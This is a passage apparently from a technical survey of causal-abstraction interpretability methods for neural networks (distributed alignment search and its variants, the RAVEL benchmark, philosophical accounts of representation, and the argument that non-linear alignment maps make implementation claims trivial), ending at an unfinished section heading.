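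Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on networks with random weights, which can't do the task. With small hidden layers, the IIA never rose above chance. It did rise when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input, because a large random network contains some directions that happen to have the right effect. They took the result as a sign that DAS can't create behaviour from nothing. The result is less reassuring for work on language models, because their layers are thousands of numbers wide.

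### Learning the size of the subspace

In plain DAS, the researcher chooses k, the number of dimensions in the subspace. For an activation with 1,024 dimensions, k has 1,024 possible values, and training a rotation for each would take too long. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns k together with the rotation.

It places the d rotated coordinates in a fixed order and gives each variable the stretch between two boundaries, b₁ and b₂, which move during training. A hard boundary would give gradient descent nothing to work with, so each coordinate i gets a weight between 0 and 1:

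m_i = σ((i − b₁)/β) · σ((b₂ − i)/β)

Here σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The weight m_i is the share of rotated coordinate i that the swap takes from the source run, and the rest comes from the base run. The temperature β sets how blurred the boundaries are. It starts at 50, which gives a coordinate 50 places inside one boundary and far from the other a weight of 0.73. At its final value of 0.1, a coordinate a single place inside has a weight above 0.99. For the final evaluation every weight is set to exactly 0 or 1, so the reported IIA comes from ordinary swaps.

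Wu and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters that Stanford researchers had trained to follow instructions. The prompt tells Alpaca to say yes only if an item costs between two given amounts, and then states a price. Alpaca answers correctly 85% of the time. The researchers compared four causal models, each of which would solve the task perfectly:

| What the causal model stores | Highest IIA |
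|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower bound | 90% |
| Whether it is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper | 86% |
| The midpoint of the two bounds | 70% |
| The two bounds as a single interval | 72% |

One of their pairs shows how the swaps distinguish these hypotheses. In the base, the bounds are $2.50 and $7.50 and the price is $1.50, so the answer is no. In the source, the bounds are $3.50 and $8.50 and the price is $9.50. If Alpaca stores whether the price is above the lower bound, the swap replaces "false" with "true". The base's price is also below $7.50, so the answer should become yes. If Alpaca stores the midpoint, the swap replaces $5.00 with $6.00. The base's price is even further from $6.00, so the answer should stay no.

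The first two scores are at or above Alpaca's own accuracy, which is roughly the expected maximum. The 90% can exceed it because a swap can occasionally correct a mistake. The last two scores are weaker evidence, because a random rotation already scores about 60% for those models, compared with 50% for the first two. The clearest signal was at layer 10, shortly after the price, where the learned rotation for the two-comparison model scored 83% and a random one 53%. A strong signal appeared again at the last token before the answer. The subspace settled at 5 to 10% of the activation's dimensions where the method found a variable, and often shrank to nothing where it found none.

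The table reports the best of three runs at the best of many sites, so some of each score is luck. The transfer tests are therefore more persuasive. Wu and colleagues trained a rotation for the lower-bound model with the bounds fixed at $5.49 and $8.49, then used it unchanged with $2.51 and $5.51. The IIA was 94% for the old bounds and 95% for the new ones. The IIA for the two-comparison model fell only from 86% to 83% when they put irrelevant sentences in front of the prompt, and by the same amount when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". A subspace tied to the particular numbers or words used in training would have scored much lower after these changes.

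They repeated the experiment on a model of the same design with random weights. The highest IIA was 69%, barely above the 66% from always giving the most common answer, and it fell to zero in the transfer tests. They could also find subspaces in the random model that made it produce "dog" and "give". So the worry about wide random networks is justified, and testing a rotation under new conditions is a good way to guard against it.

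*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses Boundless DAS to study how language models keep to the right pronoun for a person, and the failed search for an arithmetic carry used it too. *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (2026) tests whether a network stores each position of a sequence in its own subspace. It uses a related method that drops the fixed order of coordinates. A learned table instead assigns each rotated coordinate either to one position or to a remainder that is never swapped.

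### Checking what else the subspace changes

The DAS loss rewards a subspace for changing the intended answer but doesn't penalise it for changing other answers too. Suppose we find a subspace for a city's continent, and replacing its value for Paris with its value for Tokyo makes the model place Paris in Asia. If the same swap also changes the model's answer for the language of Paris from French to Japanese, the subspace carries more than the continent.

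*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for this problem. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with at least four attributes. The Cause score is the share of swaps that change the intended attribute to the source's value, and the Iso score is the share that leave a different attribute unchanged. The Disentangle score averages the two. Replacing the whole activation is a poor strategy here because it changes every attribute at once.

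They also changed the training. Multi-task DAS (MDAS) adds a second term to the loss:

loss = (Cause loss for the target attribute) + (average Iso loss over the other attributes)

The Iso loss is the cross-entropy for giving the base's own answer when the prompt asks about something else. Huang and colleagues tested several methods on Llama-2-7B, swapping activations at the last token of the entity's name and keeping the best layer for each method. These are some of the Disentangle scores:

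| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Probe-based subspace | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| MDAS | 60.1% | 65.6% |

A sparse autoencoder represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. Its training doesn't specify which attributes to find, so its low score is not very surprising. The probe-based method learns only from attribute labels. DAS and MDAS have an obvious advantage because they train on the outcomes of swaps, which the benchmark measures. But the test entities or prompts are new, so the advantage doesn't come from memorising them.

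With any of these methods, increasing the subspace's dimension k generally raised Cause and lowered Iso. A researcher who measures only IIA on the target variable would miss the drop in Iso. In one example, intervening on a subspace for a city's continent also changed the predicted time zone 62% of the time. MDAS largely separated the two attributes, but it couldn't separate country from language, or latitude from longitude. The other supervised methods failed on the same pairs. Huang and colleagues conclude that the model itself ties these attributes together. The agreement between methods supports this conclusion, but all the methods look for linear structure at the same token, so they could all miss a separation that is nonlinear or located at another token.

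The attributes also separate gradually across layers. For a city's country, MDAS found a subspace with a fairly high Cause score from layer 8 onward, but the Iso score rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) uses RAVEL to train MDAS on Llama-3.1-8B to isolate a city's language, one of the attributes that resisted separation, with five pairs about language for every pair about another attribute. Other papers use RAVEL to evaluate sparse autoencoders. *AdaptiveK* (2025) reports a Disentangle score of 0.62 for a new design, and *C²R* (2026) uses the same kind of test to check that a change in training does no harm. These evaluations differ too much from the original for us to rank their scores against DAS.

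### Learning where to intervene

With DAS and its variants, somebody still has to choose the token. The last token of a name is a common guess, but it isn't always right. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network, a hypernetwork, to make the choice. The hypernetwork takes a description such as "the country of a city" and the target model's activations on both prompts, and outputs a subspace and a pairing of base tokens with source tokens.

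HyperDAS pairs "nna", the last token of "Vienna" in the base "Vienna is in", with "Paris" in the source "I love Paris". Swapping the subspace between those two tokens makes the model continue with "France". To get a different subspace for each concept, HyperDAS computes a vector v from the concept's description and reflects one shared subspace across the plane perpendicular to v. A reflection keeps the columns orthonormal, so the swap works exactly as in DAS. The researcher still chooses the layer.

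On RAVEL with Llama-3-8B, HyperDAS averaged 84.7% when Sun and colleagues trained a separate hypernetwork for each entity type, and 80.7% when they trained one for all types. MDAS averaged 76.0%. Most of the gain comes from cities and verbs, and the two methods score about the same on Nobel laureates. Training HyperDAS took about 2.4 times as much computation as MDAS for one attribute, but it needed less memory than MDAS for 23 attributes.

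Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a method this flexible can score well without finding a separate subspace for any attribute. The hypernetwork could learn to detect which attribute the base prompt asks about and intervene only when it matches the description, so they hide that part of the prompt from it. The hypernetwork can also blend many tokens together during training. With badly chosen settings, it reached about 94% on blended swaps but failed completely when each base token had to take its values from a single source token. They report only the scores from these one-to-one swaps.

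For cities with three-token names, HyperDAS reads from the last token of the name in the source at least 95% of the time, but tends to write to the second-to-last token in the base. If a variable is stored at one site, we would expect to read and write it there. When Sun and colleagues encouraged the hypernetwork to treat base and source alike, it selected the last token for both, and the average score fell to 76.9%, hardly better than MDAS. Verbs account for most of the fall, and for cities the symmetric version did slightly better than the original. A single symmetric hypernetwork for all entity types scored only 54.8%. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the 84.7% comes from better localisation and how much from extra freedom to steer the model. The 2026 studies of syntax and drug names went back to fitting a separate subspace at each layer they examined.

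### What a successful fit licenses

Suppose a fit has a high IIA on new pairs, a random rotation scores far lower, and the subspace still works under new conditions. We can then say only that a linear subspace of a certain size carries the variable at a certain layer and position, for inputs like those in the test. The conclusion is limited to linear subspaces because DAS searches only linear maps, and a non-linear map might find a variable where DAS finds nothing.

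A subspace can also carry a variable, in this sense, before the network has computed it. Pîslar and colleagues fitted several causal models to a version of GPT-2 small that adds three numbers. Up to layer 4, they could find each of the three numbers separately, so the network had apparently added nothing yet. But a causal model that stores only the finished sum scored 100% at every layer, including the first. The 256-dimensional subspace was large enough to hold everything about the input that affects the answer, so swapping it made the network give the answer for the source input, as the finished-sum model predicts, whether or not any addition had taken place.

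Wu and colleagues argue that an IIA of 100% identifies a correct causal structure in the network, though perhaps not the only correct one. This follows from the theory if the 100% covers every relevant pair, but a language model's score always comes from a sample of pairs. A low score justifies even weaker conclusions, because the variable may be present in a non-linear form or at another site, the training may have stopped too early, or nobody may have thought of the right causal model.

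A fit also doesn't show how the network produces the variable. In Alpaca, the subspace at layer 10 holds the result of comparing the price with the lower bound, but DAS doesn't identify the attention heads and MLPs that make the comparison. DAS also can't guarantee that the network normally uses the subspace it finds, because the loss is low for any subspace that yields the predicted output.

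## What each account predicts when activations are swapped

Swapping activations in a subspace found by distributed alignment search can make a network follow an algorithm without showing which account of the concept is right, because different accounts often predict the same output. To tell them apart, we need a base input and a source input for which they predict different outputs. Each account must therefore specify what the network stores at a particular site and what later layers do with it.

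### Three predictions for one pair

In the hierarchical equality task, the answer is true if (w = x) = (y = z). We test the concept "same" as it applies to w and x. The base input is (a, a, c, d) and the source input is (b, b, c, d). In both, w matches x and y doesn't match z, so the answer is false. We swap only the part of the activation thought to carry w.

If the network stores only the result of comparing w with x, the site holds "same" on both inputs, so the answer stays false. If it stores w and x themselves and compares them later, the swap turns (a, a, c, d) into (b, a, c, d). Now neither pair matches, so the two comparisons agree and the answer becomes true.

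The vector account fits if the network stores the result of the comparison, and the mapping account fits if it stores the items being compared, since on that account sameness is a relation between two representations and isn't itself stored. The circuit account is about which components compare the items, so to test it we repeat the swap with those components frozen (held at the values they had on the base input).

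| Account | Hypothesis | What is swapped | Predicted answer | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector | The site holds only the result of w = x | The part thought to carry w | False | True |
| Mapping | The site holds w and x, and "same" is a match between them | The part thought to carry w | True | False |
| Circuit | Certain later components compare w with x | The part thought to carry w, with those components first free and then frozen | True when free, false when frozen | The same answer both times |

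The accounts also allow other hypotheses. For example, a circuit might finish comparing w with x before this site, which would then hold only the result, as in the vector row.

With only two possible answers, no single swap can give three hypotheses three different predictions. Tasks with more possible answers do better. Suppose the base prompt contains examples of antonyms and ends with "big", while the source prompt contains examples of English words translated into French and ends with "slow". The network continues the base with "small" and the source with "lent". If we swap a subspace at the last token, the new answer tells us what the subspace carried:

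- "grand", French for "big": the relation to apply
- "fast": the word to apply it to
- "lent": both of these, or the finished answer
- "small": nothing that the network uses

We would expect "grand" if the concept is a function that the network can apply to any word, and if part of the activation selects that function. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) looks for this part at the query token, using prompts that share a subject but call for different relations. In early layers, the activations for two such prompts point in similar directions within the learned subspace, probably because the subject or the wording dominates. In later layers, their directions differ more, and the subspace accounts for more of the activation's length. Interventions on the subspace become effective in the same later layers. They are stronger evidence than the change in geometry,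 which is only a correlation. The subspace may still not contain everything relevant to the task, according to the paper.

### A stored relation or its stored ingredients

In the word example, "lent" could mean that the subspace carried the finished answer or everything needed to compute it. The equality task has the same ambiguity. To see it, keep the base (a, a, c, d) and add a second source, (a, b, c, d), in which w and x differ. The answer after the swap depends on what the swapped part carries:

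| The swapped part carries | Source (b, b, c, d) | Source (a, b, c, d) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | False | False |
| w | True | False |
| x | True | True |
| Whether w = x | False | True |
| Both w and x | False | True |

With the first source, the answer stays false even if the swap does nothing, so we need the second source. But no choice of base and source can distinguish the last two rows. If the swap replaces both w and x, later layers compare the source's w with the source's x and get the value that a stored "w = x" would have had on the source. A subspace that holds both items therefore gets the same IIA as one that holds only the relation.

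To tell the accounts apart, we have to swap just part of the subspace, as Geiger and colleagues did with their second rotation. They found no part that carried w alone in the equality network, but the same check in a language model revealed a part that carried one input alone.

### Entailment between words

The language model was BERT, a transformer with 12 layers and 768 numbers per token. Geiger and colleagues trained it further on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, until it judged perfectly whether the first sentence entails the second, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car" in place of "taxi", because a taxi is a kind of car. Negation reverses the direction, so "people are not playing sitars" does not entail "people are not playing instruments".

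The candidate algorithm stores two variables: whether there is a negation and whether the first word entails the second. If there is a negation, it reverses the relation. The researchers looked for both variables at the token from which BERT makes its classification. At layer 9, with 256 dimensions for each variable, the IIA was 100%. An algorithm that stores only the relation between the words also scored 100% there, even with 64 dimensions. BERT seemed to have computed the relation and stored the result.

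The second rotation undermined this conclusion. It isolated a part of the subspace, with half the dimensions, that carried the identity of one of the words, with an IIA of 97–98%. Geiger and colleagues concluded that the subspace was a "data structure" that held two words rather than an encoding of the relation between them.

In an example of the second test, the base contains the words "bird" and "animal", and the source contains "mallard" and "duck". The first word entails the second in both pairs, so swapping a stored relation would leave the answer at "entails". Swapping only the second word puts "duck" after "bird", and the answer should change to "neutral" because not every bird is a duck. A subspace that held only the relation couldn't produce this change.

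The results of the two experiments look similar if we consider only the score for the relation:

| What the search was for | Equality, layer 1 | Entailment, layer 9 |
|---|---|---|
| The relation | 85–99% | 100% |
| One item, anywhere in the activation | 49–52% | 93–96% |
| One item, inside the relation's subspace | 50–51% | 97–98% |

Fitting the rival algorithm, which stores one item, would already have given reason for caution about BERT, where it scored almost as high as the relation. In the equality network it scored at chance. The BERT score alone would not have ruled out that BERT held the relation in one subspace and the words in another, but the search inside the relation's subspace makes this much less likely. That search also scored higher than the search of the whole activation. Since the wider search covered every subspace available to the narrower one, it must have missed the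 best one.

The entailment result has some weaknesses. The scores are the best of three runs and were measured on the training pairs. There were only about 10,000 pairs to train a rotation matrix with 590,000 entries, so overfitting is a bigger concern than in the equality experiment. The scores also cover only one of the two words. The main text says it is the word in the first sentence, but the appendix describes swapping the word in the second.

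The test also depends on which words are used. If the source's second word is very general, such as "animal", it follows from almost any word it is paired with. The predicted answer is then usually the same whether the swap transfers the relation or the word, so only pairs like "bird" and "duck" can separate the two hypotheses. Because the new word is always either more general or more specific than the one it is compared with, a network that stored only how general each word is could also pass. It is safer to conclude that BERT stores something about each word separately than that it stores the words' identities.

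IIA can sometimes distinguish a stored result from the values used to compute it without a second rotation, if the algorithm also uses one of those values elsewhere. In the task that Wu and colleagues gave Alpaca, the price is compared with both a lower and an upper bound. Suppose the bounds are $3 and $7 in both prompts, and the price is $1 in the base and $9 in the source. Moving a stored result, "above the lower bound", from the source to the base would change the answer from no to yes, because $1 is below $7. Moving the price and the lower bound instead would leave the answer at no, because $9 is above $7. A high IIA on such pairs is evidence for a stored result, unless Alpaca stores a second copy of the price for the other comparison. In the equality and entailment tasks, each item enters only one comparison, so no such pairs exist.

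### Ingredients first, relation later

A network may also store individual items in its early layers and the relation between them in later ones. *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2024) studied vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. The models had to judge whether two objects had the same shape and colour. In the main model, patches in the first six layers attended mostly to other patches of the same object. Attention to the other object peaked at layer 6.

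In the early layers, a version of distributed alignment search found separate subspaces for shape and colour. If two objects differed only in colour, replacing the colour of one with a matching colour from another image made the model answer "same". These layers therefore hold the properties needed to judge whether two objects are the same. A harder task, the visual counterpart of hierarchical equality, used two pairs of objects. Attention within each pair peaked before attention between the pairs, as we would expect if the model compares the objects in each pair before it compares the results. However, attention patterns can't show what the model stores, and not every model had this order. A model trained from scratch had almost no heads whose attention stayed within one object.

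Lepori and colleagues also tested a prediction of the mapping account. If sameness is a match between two representations, any two matching vectors should count as the same, including vectors that no image produces. They took images in which the objects differed only in colour and inserted the same new vector into both objects' colour subspaces, to see whether the model would then treat the objects as the same. In early layers, sums of real colour vectors worked well and blends of two real ones worked to some extent. Random vectors did not work. The model's comparison therefore extends to some new colours but not to arbitrary vectors. The failure with random vectors is only weak evidence against a mapping, because unusual values could disrupt later layers in other ways.

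### When a state counts as a representation

The two words in BERT's subspace determine whether one entails the other. Someone could therefore insist that the subspace represents entailment after all. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three conditions for saying that a network's activations represent a property in a given task:

1. **Information.** The activations carry information about the property.
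2. **Use.** The system uses that information to perform the task.
3. **Misrepresentation.** It is possible, at least in principle, for an activation to misrepresent the property.

Harding draws these from the philosophy of cognitive science and offers them as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition.

A probe can test the first condition. The information that activations h carry about a property Z is H(Z) − H(Z|h), the uncertainty about Z minus the uncertainty that remains once we know h. A probe's expected cross-entropy loss can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty, so

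information ≥ H(Z) − (the probe's loss).

A probe with a low enough loss thus guarantees that the activation contains the information. For the second condition, Harding proposes removing the information, leaving the activation otherwise unchanged, and checking whether the system does worse. Since nobody knows how later layers decode the information, the intervention has to reduce the information available to every plausible successful probe, not just the one the researcher trained.

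The third condition is meant to explain errors. Harding imagines a model that labels "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical. We might explain the error by supposing that the model misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if some state of the model represents the word's part of speech and can represent it incorrectly.

Geiger, Harding and Icard apply the conditions to hierarchical equality. In the algorithm, the variable for the second pair correlates perfectly with whether y = z, and the output depends on it. If we set the variable to "different" when y and z are the same, it misrepresents them and the output is wrong. They suggest that whichever part of a network plays this variable's role inherits its content.

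BERT's subspace meets the first two conditions for entailment as well as for the words, because BERT uses the information about the words to work out whether one entails the other. The third condition distinguishes them better. A stored relation can be wrong even when the network has registered both items correctly. If the network stores only the items, an error about the relation must come from an error about an item or from the later comparison, and an error in the comparison doesn't make any stored value wrong. This is a reason to say the subspace represents the words and not entailment, although a looser reading of the condition would allow both.

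Whether a state is wrong also depends on what it is supposed to represent. *Use and usability* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an object resembling a face produces exactly the same activity in a face-selective brain area as a real face. We can call this a mistake if we assume that faces are what matters to the organism. Without an assumption like this, the activity might correctly represent "face-like". BERT's training task provides such a standard.

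*Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts conditions close to the first two but rejects the third. It argues against the idea that correct representations explain success and incorrect ones explain failure. A map of Toronto that is right only about the highways is good enough for a driver who stays on them, while an accurate map used with the compass reversed leads the driver astray every time. These examples show that accuracy alone doesn't explain success, but they don't show that a state could represent something without being able to get it wrong. The paper argues for that separately in a footnote, on the grounds that knowledge is a representational state and can't be false.

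The paper also argues against tying representation to a single task. A map of Toronto helps explain how someone finds any route in the city, and a representation of sameness should likewise help explain behaviour in more than one task. Geiger, Harding and Icard make a similar point about a child who solves hierarchical equality with shapes and faces. If she can also tell up arrows from down arrows, she should be able to solve the task with arrows. If she can't solve it, her internal state represents at most sameness within a narrower domain. A swap test with only one kind of input therefore can't show that a network represents "same" in general.

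### When the carrier is an operation

The philosopher Nicholas Shea has suggested that something like a set of points in activation space may carry a content in a neural network. This fits a rotated subspace well, since "same" can be the set of all activations with a certain value along the learned direction. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that the carrier can't be a set of points under some translations.

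In their example of an equality circuit, D₁ records whether a₁ = a₂, but D₂ computes the final answer from all four inputs. On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), a₁ matches a₂ and a₃ doesn't match a₄, so D₁ is 1, D₂ is 0 and the answer is false. Setting D₁ to 0 doesn't change the answer, because D₂ doesn't use D₁. To make the circuit behave as if a₁ and a₂ differed, we must also change the rule for D₂ so that it gives 1 when a₃ and a₄ differ. The answer then becomes true, as the equality algorithm predicts.

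It is hard to say which part of this circuit carries "a₁ and a₂ are the same". D₁ has the information, but the circuit doesn't use it. The circuit does use D₂, but D₂ also depends on a₃ and a₄. Geiger, Harding and Icard conclude that we have to think of the carrier as an operation on the circuit. On this input, the operation "set a₁ and a₂ to same" fixes D₁ at 1 and makes D₂ indicate whether a₃ = a₄. The answer stays false, and in that sense the circuit already represents a₁ and a₂ as the same. The operation "set a₁ and a₂ to different" changes the answer.

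No single direction in the original circuit carries this variable, even though the translated circuit passes every swap test for it. On any single input, the operation moves the original circuit from one point to another, but the direction of the move depends on the input. Here "different" moves (D₁, D₂) from (1, 0) to (0, 1). If a₃ and a₄ had matched, it would have moved them from (1, 1) to (0, 0).

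## How expressive the alignment map may be

In the equality circuit where D₂ computes the answer directly from all four inputs, the result for the second pair appears only after a non-linear translation, so a search restricted to rotations would miss it. A more powerful alignment map could find it, and the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear. But Sutter and colleagues showed that if the map can be any invertible function, then under fairly mild assumptions every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves the task. A perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) would then be no evidence for one algorithm over another.

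### The five assumptions

The theorem covers ordinary interchange interventions and recursive ones. It assumes the following:

1. The possible inputs are countable, which means that we could list them one after another.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that produces it without a tie.
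4. The network is big enough for the algorithm. Each variable gets its own coordinate, in an order that fits the order of computation, and every layer has at least one coordinate to spare.
5. The network solves the task.

The first assumption holds for text and digital images. In theory, it fails for hierarchical equality, where the items are vectors of real numbers, although a computer can represent only finitely many of these.

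Sutter and colleagues prove that the second condition, that different inputs produce different activations, holds with probability 1 for a transformer with random initial weights, if its numbers have unlimited precision. Many networks set negative values to zero, which could give two inputs the same activations. But when Sutter and colleagues ran 1.28 million random inputs through their trained equality network, and repeated this with ten random seeds, they never found such a pair.

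The third assumption can fail for language models with large vocabularies, which may be unable to produce certain tokens, though this seems to be rare in practice.

### A lookup table in the form of a map

The proof constructs the map layer by layer. In a layer with two coordinates, for example, we can assign a unique number to each activation the network can produce, and the map sets both coordinates to that number. The base's activation might become (17, 17) and the source's (42, 42). No two inputs share an activation, so 42 identifies the source, and from it we can work out the value that any variable of any algorithm would have on the source. The first coordinate can therefore represent any variable we choose.

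Now we swap the first coordinate and get (42, 17). No ordinary run produces this combination, so we can choose which activation the map turns it back into. We run the algorithm on input 17, with the variable set to its value on input 42. If the algorithm outputs "true", we pick an unused activation that makes the later layers output "true". We never run out of these, because a small enough change to an activation doesn't alter a clear output. Each output therefore has a whole region of activations, which contains more points than there are swaps.

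The combination (17, 17) is different because it comes from an ordinary run. The map has to turn it back into the original activation, and the network then gives its own answer, so the proof requires a network that solves the task. The spare coordinate preserves the base's number even when we swap every variable in the layer.

Such a map is an extreme case of overfitting. To build it, we must know every activation, the network's response to each one, and the right answer for every swap. The map need not treat similar inputs alike. The theorem proves that a perfect map exists, but not that gradient descent could find it from limited examples or that a map fitted to some swaps would work on others.

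### What trained maps achieve

Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map to see how much of this happens in practice. The identity map leaves the activations unchanged, and a search assigns neurons to variables one at a time. The orthogonal map is the kind that distributed alignment search uses. The non-linear map is a reversible network, which repeatedly adds a non-linear function of one half of the vector to the other half. Subtracting the same function undoes each step, so the map is invertible however many layers it has.

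In the hierarchical equality task, the IIA for the stored comparisons fell substantially at the third layer when the maps were orthogonal, much as in the original experiment. It was nearly perfect at all three layers when the map was a ten-layer reversible network. A powerful enough map therefore removes the difference between layers, which had seemed to show where the network keeps the comparisons.

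The algorithm that stores the identity of w was an exception. Its IIA stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, even though the theorem implies that a perfect map exists. The reversible network was probably too small. When Sutter and colleagues trained it on 1.28 million swaps, it didn't exceed 55% even on those same swaps. When they trained it on only 1,000 swaps, it memorised them, scoring above 99%.

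The distances between activations suggest why this table is so hard to learn. Sutter and colleagues measured the distance between the closest inputs that agree on both comparisons, and between the closest inputs that don't. The second distance is about twice the first in the raw inputs, and about 45 times the first at the third layer. The network has squeezed together inputs that it can treat alike, and a map would have to separate them again to recover w.

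Geiger, Harding and Icard find these difficulties somewhat reassuring, and write that even multi-layered reversible networks couldn't learn the required maps. That is true for the algorithm that stores w, but the networks learned maps for the other two algorithms almost perfectly.

### When the right algorithm is known

We can't determine from these scores which algorithm the equality network uses. In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues chose the network's algorithm in advance. The task has three pairs of items, and the answer is true if pairs 1 and 2 both match or pairs 2 and 3 both match. One algorithm stores whether pairs 1 and 2 both match and whether pairs 2 and 3 both match, and answers true if either holds. Another stores whether pair 2 matches and whether pair 1 or pair 3 does, and answers true if both hold. The two algorithms always agree on ordinary inputs.

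The researchers trained one network to follow each algorithm. During training they swapped fixed groups of neurons in the second layer and adjusted the network's weights until the outputs agreed with the algorithm. They then froze the network and fitted maps for both algorithms. These are the approximate IIAs at the second layer:

| Network trained to use | Algorithm tested | Orthogonal map | Reversible network |
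|---|---|---|---|
| (1 and 2) or (2 and 3) | (1 and 2) or (2 and 3) | 100% | 100% |
| | 2 and (1 or 3) | 75% | Close to 100% |
| 2 and (1 or 3) | 2 and (1 or 3) | 100% | 100% |
| | (1 and 2) or (2 and 3) | 65% | 100% |

The right algorithm scores higher both times when the alignment map is orthogonal, but the wrong one scores about as well when the map is a reversible network. This is the most damaging result for unrestricted maps, because the networks being tested solve the task and one of the two algorithms is known to be wrong.

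However, the training put each variable into its own group of neurons, so the orthogonal maps, which are linear, were bound to find it. The experiment shows that linear maps can pick out the right algorithm when a network encodes the variables linearly, but not how often networks do so. The scores of 65% and 75% are also well above the 50% that a swap with no effect would get, so an intermediate IIA needn't mean that the network partly follows the algorithm.

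### Networks that can't do the task

Sutter and colleagues also fitted maps to networks with random weights. For hierarchical equality, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% at the first layer of an untrained network. As the network learned the task, simpler maps gradually caught up.

For indirect object identification, Sutter and colleagues tested four Pythia language models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, against the algorithm that stores the order of the names. Their version of the task allows only the first tokens of the two names as answers, so guessing would be right about half the time. Only the two largest models learn the task. Yet with reversible networks as maps, IIA was perfect or nearly perfect for all four models before the models were trained. After training, it was lower for the two smallest. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the activations of these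 models become concentrated in a few directions, which makes the information harder for the map to extract.

The theorem doesn't cover these results, because it assumes the network solves the task. But its construction suggests how they are possible. A swap between two different inputs creates a combination that never occurs in an ordinary run, meaning one without a swap. The map can send this combination to an activation that gives the right answer, however bad the network's ordinary answers are. Only ordinary runs show that the network can't solve the task. Causal abstraction also requires the two models to agree on those runs, so a random network with an IIA of 100% still doesn't meet the definition.

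An easy precaution is to report the network's ordinary accuracy next to the IIA. If the IIA is much higher, the map is probably doing part of the task itself. This wouldn't have helped in the experiment with the two known algorithms, because the networks were already over 99.9% accurate.

### An older argument about rocks and computers

Philosophers faced a similar problem when they asked what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. Suppose we only need to pair the system's successive states with those of the computation. A rock passes through many slightly different states in a minute. If a program goes through the states A, B, A, we can label the rock's first three states A, B and A, and conclude that the rock runs the program. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 used arguments of this kind against naive theories of implementation.

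David Chalmers replied that a computation's state has parts, that each must correspond to a separate part of the physical system, and that the causal relations between the parts must be the same in both. The rock doesn't meet these conditions, because we labelled only what happened to it, and the labels don't determine what would have happened if one part had been different.

Causal abstraction is a precise version of this stricter standard, since it gives each variable its own coordinates and tests what happens when one variable changes. Geiger, Harding and Icard regard the theorem as a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's and Searle's because it succeeds despite the causal requirements that many people had expected to block such arguments. We choose where each swap in the network leads after working out the right answer, much as we choose the rock's labels after seeing its states.

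One could respond by allowing only "natural" maps, or by requiring an independent account of what the network's states represent. Geiger, Harding and Icard object that neither requirement follows from the interventionist view of explanation, on which explaining something means knowing how to control it. Anyone who had the map from the proof could make the network follow the algorithm on every swap. They therefore conclude, as they did for the contrived equality circuit, that the network implements the algorithm, but that this may be a poor guide to how the network will behave on new inputs or after further training.

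Their position is consistent, but it means that saying a network "implements" an algorithm claims very little. In the proof's construction, interventions do control the network's output, but the map contains all of the algorithm's answers, and the network only turns the chosen activation into an output. Most researchers who report a high IIA mean to claim more than this kind of control.

### The same dispute over probes

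The debate over which alignment maps to allow repeats one about probes from around 2019 and 2020. Some researchers favoured simple probes because a powerful probe can memorise which label goes with which input. Others favoured the most accurate probe because it gives the best estimate of the information in the activations. But if no layer loses information about the input, a strong enough probe can recover anything that follows from the input, so its success reveals little about the network. According to Sutter and colleagues, researchers never settled the matter.

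Interventions seemed to solve this problem with probes, because they test whether the network uses the information. A powerful alignment map brings the problem back in a worse form, because it also determines which activation the later layers receive after a swap, whereas a probe only reads activations.

Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. We may miss variables that the network stores non-linearly if we allow only linear maps, but once we allow non-linear maps, we have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, and nobody has a principled way to do so.

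They met the dilemma in the task with three pairs. As they trained a network in the normal way, the IIA of orthogonal maps for "(1 and 2) or (2 and 3)" rose and then fell in the last two layers, while the IIA of reversible networks stayed nearly perfect. They suggest that the network may have started with a simple code and moved to a non-linear one. It may also have stopped using these variables altogether. We can't tell which from the reversible networks, because their IIA would be high in both cases.

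### Restricting the map to linear functions

The simplest constraint is to allow only linear maps. Besides being convenient, this suits the way networks compute, because attention heads and MLPs begin by multiplying the rescaled residual stream by a matrix and so can pick out a linearly coded variable in a single step. Geiger, Harding and Icard note that neuroscientists use a similar rule of thumb, treating information as easy for other brain areas to read if a linear decoder can find it. Linear codes are therefore convenient for a network, but it could also use non-linear ones, since an MLP can decode them with a little more computation.

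The experiments mostly support constraining the alignment map. Orthogonal maps identified the right algorithm where it was known. In the largest Pythia model, their interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) roughly followed the model's own accuracy during training and came close to 100% only at the end. With the most complex reversible network as the map, IIA was nearly 100% throughout, even on the untrained model. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to take this as support for linear representations, but admit that they can't formally explain why it should count.

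The IIA of the orthogonal maps was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even these constrained maps may have learned some of the task. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some linear maps can link unrelated features into a spurious variable, and that the risk grows as the maps become more expressive.

### Testing on new inputs

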